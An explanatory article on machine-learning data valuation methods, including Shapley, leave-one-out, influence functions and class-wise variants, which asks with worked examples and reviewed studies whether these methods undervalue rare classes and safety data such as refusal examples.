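# Do data valuation methods undervalue safety-relevant training data?

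## How training data is given a value

Data valuation assigns a number to a training example, or to a whole dataset, for what it contributes to a trained model. Engineers use these numbers to find mislabelled examples, to choose which data to keep when they cannot train on all of it, and to decide what to collect or buy next. Some researchers would also like to use them to pay people for their data. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) describe a data market they were building with a large American hospital in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. Patients submit parts of their medical records, analysts pay to train a model on them, and the market has to split the payment fairly among the patients.

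Almost all of these numbers are based on how well the model performs, usually on ordinary test data, so they may understate the value of data that mainly helps elsewhere. Safety-relevant data is training data that mainly affects how a model behaves in harmful, rare or adversarial situations. It includes rare cases, which are examples of things a model will seldom encounter, such as an uncommon disease in a collection of medical scans. It also includes refusal examples, which pair a harmful request, such as one for help building a weapon, with a response declining it. A third kind is adversarial data, which pairs inputs designed to make a model fail, such as a weapons request presented as fiction, with the responses the developer wants. The kinds overlap, since a weapons request presented as fiction and paired with a refusal is both a refusal example and adversarial data.

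Refusal examples can also do damage by teaching a model to decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a fault known as over-refusal. A valuation based mostly on ordinary prompts will measure that damage but miss most of the examples' benefit. No single study has settled whether valuation methods undervalue safety-relevant data, and the answer depends partly on how each method calculates value.

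### Utility and marginal contribution

Let N be a training set of n pieces of data, where a piece can be a single example or everything that one supplier provides. The utility function U scores each subset S of N by the test performance of a model trained on S, most often its accuracy on held-out examples. The marginal contribution of piece i to S is U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S), the change in utility from adding i to S.

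This change depends heavily on S. A thousand photographs of dogs greatly improve a new classifier but barely improve one already trained on a million others. So a method has to choose which subsets to use and how much weight to give each.

The leave-one-out value uses a single subset, namely all the rest of the training data:

LOO(i) = U(N) − U(N ∖ {i})

Leave-one-out valuation of n items takes n + 1 training runs, one on all the data and one with each item removed. This is practical when the items are datasets from ten suppliers, but impractical when they are ten million individual examples.

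The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team. Imagine that the pieces of data arrive one at a time in a random order, and that each receives credit for the improvement at the moment of its arrival. The Shapley value is the average of that credit over all n! possible orders:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of ( U(P ∪ {i}) − U(P) )

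where P is the set of pieces that arrived before i. Collecting the orders that share the same P gives an equivalent formula over subsets:

φ(i) = Σ over S ⊆ N ∖ {i} of (1/n) × ( U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) ) / C(n−1, |S|)

Here C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S| that leave out i. Each subset size from 0 to n − 1 therefore gets a total weight of 1/n, divided equally among the subsets of that size.

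The case for this particular average rests on four axioms. As Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, set out, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all of them (taking the utility of no data as zero):

- Null player: a piece that never changes the utility of any subset gets zero.
- Symmetry: two pieces that make the same marginal contribution to every subset get the same value.
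- Linearity: if the utility is a sum of two scores, a piece's value is the sum of its values under each score.
- Efficiency: the values of all the pieces add up to U(N), the utility of the whole training set.

Linearity matters for safety because, if a test score averages over ordinary and dangerous prompts, the value of a piece of training data is the same weighted average of its values on the two kinds of prompt. Efficiency makes the Shapley value usable for dividing a payment, because the whole payment is distributed. It is also the axiom that rules out alternatives such as the leave-one-out value, which satisfies the other three.

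Dropping the efficiency requirement gives a family of rules called semivalues. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, write these by replacing the factor 1/n in the subset formula with a weight w(|S|), where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1 across subset sizes. Equal weights across sizes give the Shapley value, and putting all the weight on the largest size, n − 1, gives leave-one-out. The Banzhaf value, also from game theory, weights every subset equally, so medium sizes get most of the weight because most subsets are of medium size. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, point out that many applications need only a ranking of the data, which does not require the values to add up to a particular total.

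### What Shapley values cost, and Data Shapley

Computing an exact Shapley value requires training a model on every subset of the data to measure that subset's utility. With twenty suppliers, this takes about a million training runs. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) introduced a workable approximation called Data Shapley. The algorithm adds pieces of data one by one in a random order, retraining the model and recording the change in score after each addition. Once the score is within a set tolerance of the full-data score, it records zero for the remaining pieces and starts again with a new random order. The average change recorded for each piece converges on its Shapley value.

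Even so, sampling takes a lot of computation. Jia and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing an error bound for n pieces of data takes on the order of n² log n training runs, or about n (log n)² with a more efficient scheme they propose. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, add that several later studies found no clear advantage from that scheme in practice.

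Treating a whole source as one piece helps a lot. Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 British health centres by how much their patients' records improved models that predict cancer. The Nottingham centre's value was clearly negative for colon cancer. Ghorbani and Zou suspect this is because healthy and diagnosed patients in its records hardly differed in age, whereas in the general population older people are more likely to be diagnosed. So data can lose value because it differs from the population in the test set, even if nothing is wrong with it.

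In another experiment, they found the opposite. They took a set of face photographs in which 21% of the subjects were women and 5% were black, and valued each photograph by how much it helped a gender classifier on a second set, balanced by sex and skin colour. Every photograph with a negative value showed a man, and the most valuable fifth showed women. Dropping the negative photographs and weighting the rest in proportion to their value raised accuracy on balanced test images from 84.1% to 91.5%. The scarce data received high Shapley values here because the second set contained enough of the people whom the training set lacked.

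### Influence functions

For single examples in a large model, even leave-one-out is out of reach. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed a shortcut from robust statistics. Give training example z a slightly larger weight in the training loss, and the best parameters shift slightly. Calculus yields the rate of that shift with no retraining at all, and from it the effect on the loss at a test example z′:

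I(z, z′) = − ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss on z fastest. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If the influence I is negative, giving z more weight lowers the loss on z′, so z is helpful for z′. Deleting z changes its weight by −1/n, so −I/n estimates the leave-one-out change in test loss. To value z for a behaviour such as refusing, one averages its influence over a target set of examples of that behaviour.

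Koh and Liang describe the H⁻¹ in the middle as the resistance of the other training points. When an example pushes the parameters in a direction that the rest of the data barely constrains, it meets little resistance and has more influence. Rare examples can therefore score very high, but only if the target set also depends on that direction.

Computing the formula exactly takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n examples and p parameters, and p is in the billions for a language model. Approximations reduce this to a modest number of passes over the data. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compressed the gradients of 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters into 334 gibibytes of storage and scored all of them against 1,000 queries in under four minutes. That time excludes the initial gradient pass over the whole corpus, which still requires substantial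 computation.

Influence estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks. On a simple digit classifier, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of deleting points and retraining. But their derivation assumes that the loss surface has a single, well-defined minimum. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) explains that deep networks' Hessians have no inverse, so practitioners have to modify the formula. Li and colleagues tested their own version on a small language model, GPT2-small, by removing 50 examples one at a time and retraining under 50 random seeds. The rank correlation between estimated and measured effects averaged about 0.40, so the estimates were informative about which examples matter but had a lot of error.

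### In-Run Data Shapley

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, found a way to get Shapley values without retraining, by computing them step by step while the model trains. At step t the training algorithm takes a batch of examples and moves the parameters wₜ a short distance against the sum of their gradients, scaled by a learning rate ηₜ. Define the utility of a subset of the batch as the fall in validation loss that this one step would produce if only that subset took part. Because the step is small, a first-order approximation turns the fall into a plain sum, with one term for each example z:

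value of z at step t ≈ ηₜ × ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z)

where z′ is a validation example and ℓ is the loss. In a plain sum nothing interacts, so an example makes the same marginal contribution to every subset, and its Shapley value is simply its own term. Nobody has to enumerate subsets. Linearity then allows adding up the terms over all the steps of the run.

Wang and colleagues compute these dot products from quantities that ordinary training already produces, so the first-order version runs at close to normal training speed. A second-order version takes roughly twice as long, but it spreads credit among near-copies by correcting for interactions between examples in the batch.

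One experiment tested the method on GPT2-small, trained on about 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. Around 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values. When retrained without those texts, the model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps.

In-Run Data Shapley needs its validation examples before training starts, so a developer who thinks of a new danger afterwards can at best approximate the values from saved checkpoints. Each step's calculation also starts from the parameters that the full dataset produced, so the total does not quite show what a model trained without the example would have been like. The original derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update using the history of past gradients. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley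 for Adam Optimizer*, found that scores from the original formula tracked true contributions under Adam poorly in one comparison, with a correlation of about 0.11, though the correlation was 0.84 in another. In tests on small models, their corrected version exceeded a correlation of 0.99 and kept about 95% of normal training speed.

### Benchmark gain

People who work with whole datasets can use a cruder measure called benchmark gain, which is the change in benchmark scores when a dataset is added to or removed from the training mix. If the developer removes the dataset from the final mix, the gain is a leave-one-out value that treats the whole dataset as one piece of data and uses the average benchmark score as the utility. If the developer adds the dataset to a smaller base mix, the gain is its marginal contribution to that mix, which could differ for another base mix.

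Comparing k datasets against one common mix takes k + 1 training runs. Smaller trial models reduce the compute needed, but their results may not carry over to the large model. A dataset's measured value also depends on the choice of benchmarks. If a developer averages twenty benchmarks and only one tests safety, a dataset that raises the safety score from 0 to 0.9 raises the average by 0.045. This is slightly less than the gain from a dataset that raises each of the other nineteen scores by 0.05.

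### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a chat model on some combination of three sources. The model scores 0.80 on ordinary prompts when trained on chat source A or B alone, and 0.90 when trained on both. Refusal source R does not raise the score on ordinary prompts, but it raises the score on dangerous prompts from 0 to 0.9. It also causes some over-refusal, which lowers the ordinary score by 0.01 whenever A or B is present. The utility is the average score over all test prompts, of which 1% are dangerous, so U = 0.99 × (ordinary score) + 0.01 × (dangerous score).

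With all three sources, U = 0.99 × 0.89 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.8901. There are six orders of arrival, and each source receives the following credit in each:

| Order of arrival | A | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, R | 0.7920 | 0.0990 | −0.0009 |
| A, R, B | 0.7920 | 0.0990 | −0.0009 |
| B, A, R | 0.0990 | 0.7920 | −0.0009 |
| B, R, A | 0.0990 | 0.7920 | −0.0009 |
| R, A, B | 0.7821 | 0.0990 | 0.0090 |
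| R, B, A | 0.0990 | 0.7821 | 0.0090 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.44385 | 0.44385 | 0.0024 |

R gets 0.0024 of the total value of 0.8901, about a quarter of one per cent, although the model refuses dangerous requests only because of R. Its value is even lower under other semivalues, at about 0.0016 for Banzhaf and −0.0009 for leave-one-out. A developer who deleted everything with a negative leave-one-out value would therefore delete R, and the model would lose its entire ability to refuse.

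Suppose only the share of dangerous prompts in the test set, p, changes, while the training data and the model's behaviour stay the same. By linearity, R's Shapley value is 0.9p − 0.0067(1 − p), where 0.0067 is the average loss from over-refusal across the six orders. The value is about −0.006 at p = 0.1%, crosses zero near 0.7%, and reaches about 0.447, half of the total value, at p = 50%.

The example favors R by assuming that refusal data works by itself, without chat data to teach the model how to hold a conversation. If R raised the dangerous score only when A or B was also present, it would get no credit in the two orders where it comes first, and its Shapley value at p = 1% would fall to −0.0006. In those orders, the credit for safety would go to the chat source added next.

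### Duplicates

Overlap between sources also changes their values. Suppose two refusal sets, R1 and R2, are interchangeable, and the utility is the dangerous-prompt score alone. Either set provides the full 0.9, and having both adds nothing. Removing only one set leaves the score unchanged, so each has a leave-one-out value of 0. These values sum to 0, which implies that the refusal data is worthless, but removing both sets would lower the score by 0.9. The Shapley value credits the full 0.9 to whichever set is added first. Each set comes first in half of the orderings, so each gets 0.45.

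With ten interchangeable sets, each has a Shapley value of 0.09, and the values still add up to 0.9. The Banzhaf value of each falls below 0.002, because a random subset almost always contains another copy. The efficiency axiom, which requires the values to add up to the total, is therefore useful at least for dividing a payment.

But Shapley values also mislead when used to choose data. Keeping R1 alone preserves all of the 0.9, twice its Shapley value. Tian and colleagues trace such failures to a utility that averages over different roles, such as different classes of image. Two examples can have the same value even though one repeats what the model already does well and the other fills a gap. Choosing the highest-valued examples can therefore fill a training set with duplicates or with data from one class.

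### Three meanings of "undervalued"

A complaint that safety data is undervalued may mean that the estimate is wrong for the stated utility. Wang and Jia computed values for 20 images in a picture-classification dataset five times, changing only the random seed of the training runs. The average correlation between the rankings from different runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, which is almost zero. Noise like this can easily hide the value of a source like R. A test set of 1,000 prompts would contain about ten dangerous ones, and the sampling error on a single score near 0.89 would be about 0.01, four times R's value, though comparing models on the same prompts cancels part of this error. Noise pushes values up as often as down, so to show undervaluation in this sense, one would need to find errors that systematically lower the estimated value of safety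 data in particular.

The complaint may instead be that the utility leaves out safety or gives it too little weight. At p = 0.1%, R's value of −0.006 is the correct Shapley value for a test set in which only 0.1% of prompts are dangerous. A developer might copy that share from real traffic, but dangerous prompts can account for a larger share of the potential harm, since one answer that helps somebody build a weapon may outweigh many clumsy replies about cooking. Ghorbani and Zou explicitly present a data value as relative to the learning algorithm, the metric and the other training data. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) reports that in real valuations, the choice among defensible utilities decided whether 2% to 5% of examples survived a filter that drops the lowest-valued tenth. Correcting this kind of undervaluation requires a different utility, because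 better estimation would not change what the utility measures.

In the remaining sense, data is undervalued when its price is below its benefit to society. This can happen even when the utility is sensible and the estimate is exact. Suppose a harmful answer costs the developer $1 in lost business and costs a stranger $20. A developer that considers only its own finances will pay at most $1 for refusal data that prevents the answer, because it ignores the stranger's loss. Shapley values cannot correct this, since they only divide the total they are given. Ghorbani and Zou did not propose paying people exactly according to these values, and they listed privacy among the factors their framework leaves out.

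In all three senses, data has both a total value and a marginal value. The total value of refusal data is what the model would lose without any of it, and the marginal value is what the next example adds. The total can be enormous while the marginal value is close to zero, as with R1 and R2. A developer who already has a hundred thousand good refusal examples may be right to pay almost nothing for another, but would be making a serious mistake to delete them all. So a near-zero value for a single refusal example is not by itself evidence that anybody has undervalued refusal data. Removing the whole group, retraining, and testing on dangerous prompts gives much better evidence.

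## Rare classes under Shapley valuation

A classifier with one rare class is convenient for studying undervaluation because every example has a label and researchers can measure performance on the rare class separately. They have studied both data suppliers who each keep their data private and individual rows of a table. In both settings, Shapley values based on overall accuracy were often lower for rare data. How far that counts as undervaluation depends on what value one considers fair.

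### Mavericks in federated learning

Federated learning trains one model across many participants, called clients, without pooling their data. In each round, a central server picks some clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains it on its own data and returns the new parameters, and the server averages them, usually giving more weight to clients with more data. The server also needs a measure of each client's contribution to choose and reward clients.

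Huang, Chen and colleagues argue in *Is Shapley Value fair?* (2021) that Shapley values underestimate "Mavericks", clients that hold nearly all the data of one class. For example, a clinic that specialises in a rare disease might be the only client with records of it. Several Mavericks can each hold a different class or jointly hold the same one.

A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose five clients train a classifier for ten equally common kinds of clothing. Four ordinary clients each hold plenty of examples of the same nine kinds, and the fifth, a Maverick, holds all the examples of the tenth, trousers. The first ordinary client to join raises accuracy by 0.9 and the other three add nothing, while the Maverick adds 0.1 whenever it joins. The ordinary clients split the 0.9 equally, so each has a Shapley value of 0.225. The Maverick has the lowest value, 0.1, even though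 it is the only client the others can't replace. Leave-one-out valuation reverses the ranking, giving the Maverick 0.1 and every other client 0.

Huang and colleagues make their own argument about single training rounds. It starts from an influence index, which resembles a leave-one-out value for one round:

Inf(k) = L(average of all selected clients' models) − L(the same average without client k)

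Here L is the loss. The Shapley value for the round averages the same kind of difference over subsets of the selected clients. A Maverick's data differ from other clients' data, so Huang and colleagues reason that leaving out its update moves the average model further from the global one than leaving out an ordinary client's. They derive a higher loss without the Maverick, and therefore a lower index for it. Later in training the two averages become similar, so the indices converge. They conclude that Mavericks get too little credit early on and only average credit later, despite having more data.

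A lower index is supposed to mean less credit, but the formula implies the reverse. It subtracts the loss without the client from the loss with it, so a helpful client has a negative index, and the more it helps, the lower its index. A supporting step in the supplement also treats Σ P log P as entropy, when it is negative entropy, and correcting the sign breaks the derivation. The argument is still right that a client with a single class does badly by itself, so a Maverick earns little credit in the orders where it comes first. But the evidence that Mavericks score low comes mainly from the simulations.

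### What the simulations found

Huang and colleagues simulated 50 clients training small neural networks on public image datasets, with five clients taking part in each round. Most experiments had one Maverick, which held all the data for one class. In one set-up it held five times as much data as any other client, so it had more than half of the data in any round it joined.

On Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (pictures of animals and vehicles), a lone Maverick's Shapley value started below the average of the five selected clients and then rose towards it. With two or three Mavericks, the values stayed close to average, with almost no early deficit.

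Huang and colleagues still call an average value unfair, because their measure of fairness compares a client's share of the credit with its share of the data:

fairness = 1 − |share of data − share of credit|

The fairness score, averaged over clients and rounds, rose from slightly below 0.8 to nearly 0.85 during training, where 1 is ideal. If five clients had equal credit and one held five times as much data as each of the others, their average fairness would be about 0.86, so a score near 0.85 is roughly what equal credit would produce. The Shapley axioms do not make credit proportional to the quantity of data, and there is a good reason not to want that, since a client could then increase its share by copying its own examples. The fairness score therefore does not show that the Maverick's value is wrong.

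The effect on training is better evidence. A server that chooses clients in proportion to their Shapley values rarely picks the Maverick early, when the missing class would help the model most. In one comparison, this method took about 100 rounds to approach its best accuracy, while Huang and colleagues' alternative, FedEMD, did so almost immediately. FedEMD at first favours clients whose mix of classes is far from the overall mix, then gradually stops favouring them.

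FedEMD also beat random selection on all four image datasets when the server weighted clients by their amount of data. On Fashion-MNIST, it reached 99% of random selection's accuracy in about 80 rounds, while random selection needed about 111. On STL-10, which has far fewer images, FedEMD needed 95 rounds and random selection needed 180. Under a different averaging scheme, FedEMD had almost no advantage on CIFAR-10 (140.0 rounds against 140.7).

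Huang and colleagues also tried including the Maverick in every round. Accuracy was higher than with random selection at first but lower in the long run, because most of the images in each round were of trousers. A low value late in training can therefore be correct, because more data from the rare class can make the model worse, even though the model still depends on having learned that class.

### Giving difficult classes more weight

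Yang, Jarin and colleagues (2024), in *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning*, again found lower ordinary Shapley values for Mavericks, and proposed a remedy called FedMS. The server calculates a separate Shapley value φ(i, c) for each client i and class c. The utility for class c is V(c), the share of validation examples of that class that the model gets right. A client's score is then a weighted sum:

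score(i) = Σ over c of β(c) × φ(i, c)

β(c) = exp((1 − V(c))/T) / Σ over all classes d of exp((1 − V(d))/T)

The weight β(c) is larger for classes the model currently gets wrong, and a smaller temperature T makes the difference sharper.

The Maverick benefits from the class weights, not from splitting accuracy by class. If all classes are equally common and have equal weights, linearity gives back the ordinary Shapley values. Suppose the clothing model is right 90% of the time on nine kinds and never on trousers. At T = 1, trousers get a weight of about 0.21 instead of 0.1. At T = 0.25 they get 0.80, which would raise the Maverick's score in the earlier example from 0.1 to 0.80 and lower each ordinary client's from 0.225 to about 0.05. Once the model is as accurate on trousers as on the other kinds, the weights even out and the bonus disappears.

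Yang and colleagues tested FedMS with 50 clients, two of which were Mavericks with one class each. On handwritten digits, FedMS reached 82.9% accuracy, while six other selection methods scored between 73.5% and 74.5%. On CIFAR-10, it reached 64.8%, while the others scored between 59.9% and 62.7%. A model that never recognises two of the ten digits can't score much above 80%, so the FedMS model must have learned something from the Mavericks. Three of the other methods did about as well without Mavericks as with them. One of these was FedEMD, so the advantage it had in Huang and colleagues' simulations did not appear in this set-up.

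Mavericks also received larger rewards under FedMS, but this is less convincing than the accuracy gain. Yang and colleagues calculated the FedMS rewards with their own formula and the competing methods' rewards with ordinary Shapley values, which favours this result. Some of the accuracy gain may come from a second change in FedMS, which in each round keeps only the updates from the subset of clients with the best total accuracy across classes.

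A bonus for rare data also gives people a reason to fake such data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could pose as Mavericks and leave defences to future work.

### Climate simulations that crash

In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance (2025) examined values for single rows of data. They trained logistic regression, a simple model, on nine public tables with 417 to 1,600 training rows each, and used accuracy as the utility. They compared leave-one-out values, Ghorbani and Zou's Data Shapley, and gradient Shapley, a faster version that takes one training step on each row in turn instead of retraining the model. Some experiments included other methods.

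One tabular dataset describes 540 runs of a climate simulation, and the model must predict whether each run succeeds or crashes. Successes make up 91.3% of the data. Data Shapley and gradient Shapley both gave crashes lower values than successes.

A plausible explanation is that the utility is test accuracy. At that rate, only about nine of the 108 test runs would be crashes, so a model that always predicts success is already right about 91% of the time. A crash example can raise accuracy only by helping the model predict those nine or so runs correctly, and it may cause mistakes on the other 99.

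Deleting the rows with the lowest Shapley values therefore removed a disproportionate number of crashes. In one version of the experiment, it also lowered accuracy at first, while deleting the highest-valued rows at first raised it. This is the opposite of what should happen, which suggests that the values were a poor guide even to the accuracy they were meant to measure. The test set is so small, though, that classifying a single run differently changes accuracy by almost a percentage point.

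By contrast, Naggita and LaChance found that deleting the rows with the lowest leave-one-out values made the two classes more balanced. This fits the clothing example, where the Maverick had the highest leave-one-out value and the lowest Shapley value.

### Dropping the lowest-valued fifth

To see how general the pattern was, Naggita and LaChance removed some entries from each of the nine tables, filled the gaps, and valued the rows again. They tried twelve ways of handling the gaps, three amounts of missing data and three patterns of missingness, for 108 combinations per table. They then dropped the lowest-valued 20% of rows and compared the sizes of the smallest and largest classes.

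| Method | Tables in which classes became less balanced |
|---|---|
| Gradient Shapley | All nine, in every combination |
| Data Shapley | Seven to nine, depending on the combination |
| Leave-one-out | Varied widely, for example two in one combination and eight in another |

Dropping the highest-valued 20% did less damage. It usually made the classes less balanced in four of the nine tables under Data Shapley and in two under gradient Shapley.

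These counts overstate the evidence about rarity, because a table whose classes start out equal can only become less balanced. Naggita and LaChance compared each reduced table with the full one rather than with one that had lost a random 20% of its rows. One of the nine tables holds handwritten digits, and each digit makes up about a tenth of the rows. After they removed the fifth of the rows that gradient Shapley valued lowest, only 0.2% of the remaining rows were fives and 3.3% were fours. About three of the original 160 or so fives were left, and the resulting model was less accurate. The fives were not rare to begin with, so gradient Shapley can undervalue a class for reasons other than rarity.

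### Class-wise Shapley

Class-wise Shapley narrowed the gap in the climate data, giving crashes and successes similar ranges of values. Schoch, Xu and Ji (2022), in *CS-Shapley*, designed it for a different purpose, which was to find mislabelled examples. An example with the wrong label can raise overall accuracy while harming the class it supposedly belongs to, and an ordinary Shapley value does not distinguish this from real help. For an example of class y, they replace accuracy with

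v(S) = a_in × exp(a_out)

where a_in is the number of correct answers on class y, divided by the size of the whole validation set, and a_out is the same for all other classes. The two add up to ordinary accuracy. The method averages marginal contributions over subsets of class y while holding the data from other classes fixed, and then repeats this for many random selections of the other data.

Suppose a_in is 0.03 for crashes and a_out is 0.90 for successes. Adding one crash example raises a_in by 0.01 and lowers a_out by 0.01, so accuracy does not change and the example's ordinary marginal contribution is zero. The class-wise utility rises from 0.03 × exp(0.90) = 0.074 to 0.04 × exp(0.89) = 0.097, so the example gets credit for helping its own class.

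Schoch and colleagues then rescale the values in each class so that they add up to the full model's a_in for that class. This probably explains much of the narrowing. If a class makes up 8.7% of both the training and the validation data, and the model classifies all of its validation examples correctly, the class receives 8.7% of the total credit for 8.7% of the rows. When the same is true of every class, they all have the same average value per row. If the model correctly classifies only a third of the crashes, their average value is a third as large. A rare class therefore doesn't compete with the others for credit, but it still gets no more weight than its share of the validation set.

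Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024), in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation*, replicated the tests of class-wise Shapley on the original nine datasets with four kinds of classifier, ran each experiment 20 times, and added other valuation methods such as the Banzhaf value. In one test, they removed the highest-valued examples and measured how quickly accuracy fell. The Banzhaf value did better than class-wise Shapley on eight of the nine datasets, with about a hundredth of the model evaluations. The exception was Covertype, a table whose seven classes range from 0.5% to 48.8% of the rows.

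In another test, they gave a fifth of the examples wrong labels and looked for them among the lowest values. Class-wise Shapley did clearly better than the other methods only on Covertype and on Click, where one class makes up 95.5% of the data. Its advantages were therefore concentrated in unbalanced data, though this is based on only two datasets. The reason is also unclear. The method was built to catch examples that help overall accuracy but harm their own class, yet Semmler and de Benito Delgado found no clear link between how common these examples were and how well the method did.

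### Groups within a class

Balancing the classes does not protect a rare group of people who are spread across several classes. Naggita and LaChance found that in a survey of contraceptive use, Data Shapley often gave lower values to women with many children, who were rare in the data. In data on German credit applicants, dropping the lowest-valued 20% reduced the ratio of women to men under both Data Shapley and gradient Shapley in all 108 combinations. But in data on Indian liver patients, keeping the rows with high Data Shapley values made the age groups more balanced. Class-wise Shapley also gave distinct ranges of values to some groups, so correcting for class may still leave gaps between groups.

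FairShap, a method by Adrian Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Nuria Oliver, changes the utility to address this. It uses a classifier that labels each case from the most similar training examples, and calculates how much each of those examples raises the chance of a correct label on each validation case. Averaging these contributions over all validation cases gives an example's value for accuracy. Combining them in other ways gives its value for fairness, such as how much it narrows the gap between men and women in the share of positive cases the classifier correctly identifies.

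Naggita and LaChance tried FairShap on the credit and liver data. In the liver data, dropping the rows that the accuracy version valued lowest reduced the minority sex's share of patients, as did dropping those valued lowest by two of the three fairness versions. But the same deletions brought the model's error rates for the two sexes closer together, so the number of rows a group loses is a poor measure of how the model treats that group.

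### How filling gaps changes the values

Values can also change a great deal for reasons unrelated to the rows. On the contraceptive data, Naggita and LaChance filled the missing entries by statistical estimation, and separately tried deleting the affected columns. They compared the two Data Shapley rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The τ was 0.32, meaning about a third of the pairs of rows swapped order. On a table of diabetes patients, τ was usually below zero between leave-one-out rankings from different ways of filling the gaps.

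Semmler and de Benito Delgado found that values were unstable even when they kept the data and the train-test split fixed. Over 20 runs of Data Shapley, no examples were consistently among the highest-valued. They conclude that most methods needed far more computation to produce reliable estimates. This kind of instability may also let a buyer choose whichever preparation of the data makes a supplier's data look cheap. Naggita and LaChance argue against using such values to set prices, partly for this reason.

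### From small classifiers to safety data

The refusal source R in the earlier worked example resembles a Maverick. It earned little credit because few test prompts were dangerous. Class-wise Shapley would keep that credit small, but weights like those in FedMS would raise it while the model is bad at refusing, which seems closer to what a developer would want.

However, the class-wise utility should not be applied directly to refusals, because it can rise when new data makes a chat model much worse. Suppose 1% of prompts are dangerous and the model refuses half of them, so a_in is 0.005. Some new data raises a_in to 0.006 but also causes enough over-refusal to lower a_out from 0.90 to 0.72. The class-wise utility still rises slightly, because the 20% relative gain on the small class outweighs the loss of 18 percentage points on everything else.

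Other findings are harder to carry over to chat models. The classifiers in these studies choose from a fixed list of labels, and each training example has exactly one label. A chat model's answer can be partly a refusal, and a model that learns to refuse one kind of request may also refuse kinds it has never seen, so a small amount of data could have more effect than it does for a class such as trousers. Accuracy also weights all errors equally. Retraining methods such as Data Shapley require too much computation for a large language model.

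Naggita and LaChance propose a simple safeguard that should work at any scale. Anyone who uses data values would publish a DValCard, a short document that describes the data, the valuation method, the utility and the order of the processing steps, and gives the results before and after applying the values. Their sample card covers the handwritten digits and shows at a glance that the fives have almost disappeared. A card for a chat model's training data could list how many refusal examples the developer deleted, along with the attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer) before and after.

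## Rare images under influence estimates and dataset pruning

Researchers can calculate influence estimates for one training image and one test image at a time, so these estimates can show which test cases a training example helps with, unlike a Shapley value based on overall accuracy. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) used them to test a theory about rare data that Feldman had proposed the year before. The theory is that natural data has a long tail of small subpopulations, such as unusual views of a bobsled, with only one or two training examples each. A model can recognize such cases only by memorizing those few examples, because nothing else in the data resembles them.

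### Memorization and influence

Feldman and Zhang define the memorization of training image i as

mem(i) = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i)

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. A typical photograph scores near 0, because the model would get it right anyway. A score near 1 means that the model gets the image right only if it has trained on that very image. The influence of i on test image j is the same difference, measured on j:

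infl(i, j) = P(correct on j after training with i) − P(correct on j after training without i)

Unlike Koh and Liang's gradient formula, this definition requires retraining, which would take millions of runs for 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the images. They trained 4,000 models for CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet, which has over a million larger pictures in 1,000 classes. Each image is missing from about 30% of the models, so the same set of models can be used to estimate every image's influence. The estimated influence of i on j is the accuracy on j among models trained with i, minus the accuracy among models trained without it.

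This estimate is a semivalue with all its weight on one subset size. If each subset held half the data, the estimate would be close to the Banzhaf value, which gives most weight to medium-sized subsets. Feldman and Zhang say it would be close to a Shapley value instead.

They then looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, where the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of its 10,000 test images, and 774 of those test images depended on just one training image. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so they are better evidence of how people collected the dataset than of rare cases. But over 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of those showed similar-looking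 things in unrelated photographs.

Removing every training image in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered average test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Those images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 percentage points lost, so accuracy on the rest of the test set barely changed.

Feldman and Zhang had chosen these training images for their effect on the same test set, so some loss was expected. Memorization scores avoid this problem because they don't depend on test images. On ImageNet, removing the 32% of training images with scores of at least 0.3 lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6. So memorized images were more valuable than average, even when measured by overall accuracy, probably because many ordinary images are redundant.

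### One test image in 10,000

An individual rare image can still have a low value. Suppose rare image A raises the probability of a correct answer from 0 to 1 on one of 10,000 test images and has no effect on the others, while ordinary image B raises it by 0.0002 on all 10,000.

value of A = (1 × 1) / 10,000 = 0.0001

value of B = (10,000 × 0.0002) / 10,000 = 0.0002

Training image B is worth twice as much as training image A, although its effect on any single test image is too small to notice. If the test image that A affects belongs to a rare group of five, A raises that group's accuracy by 20 percentage points and B raises it by 0.02.

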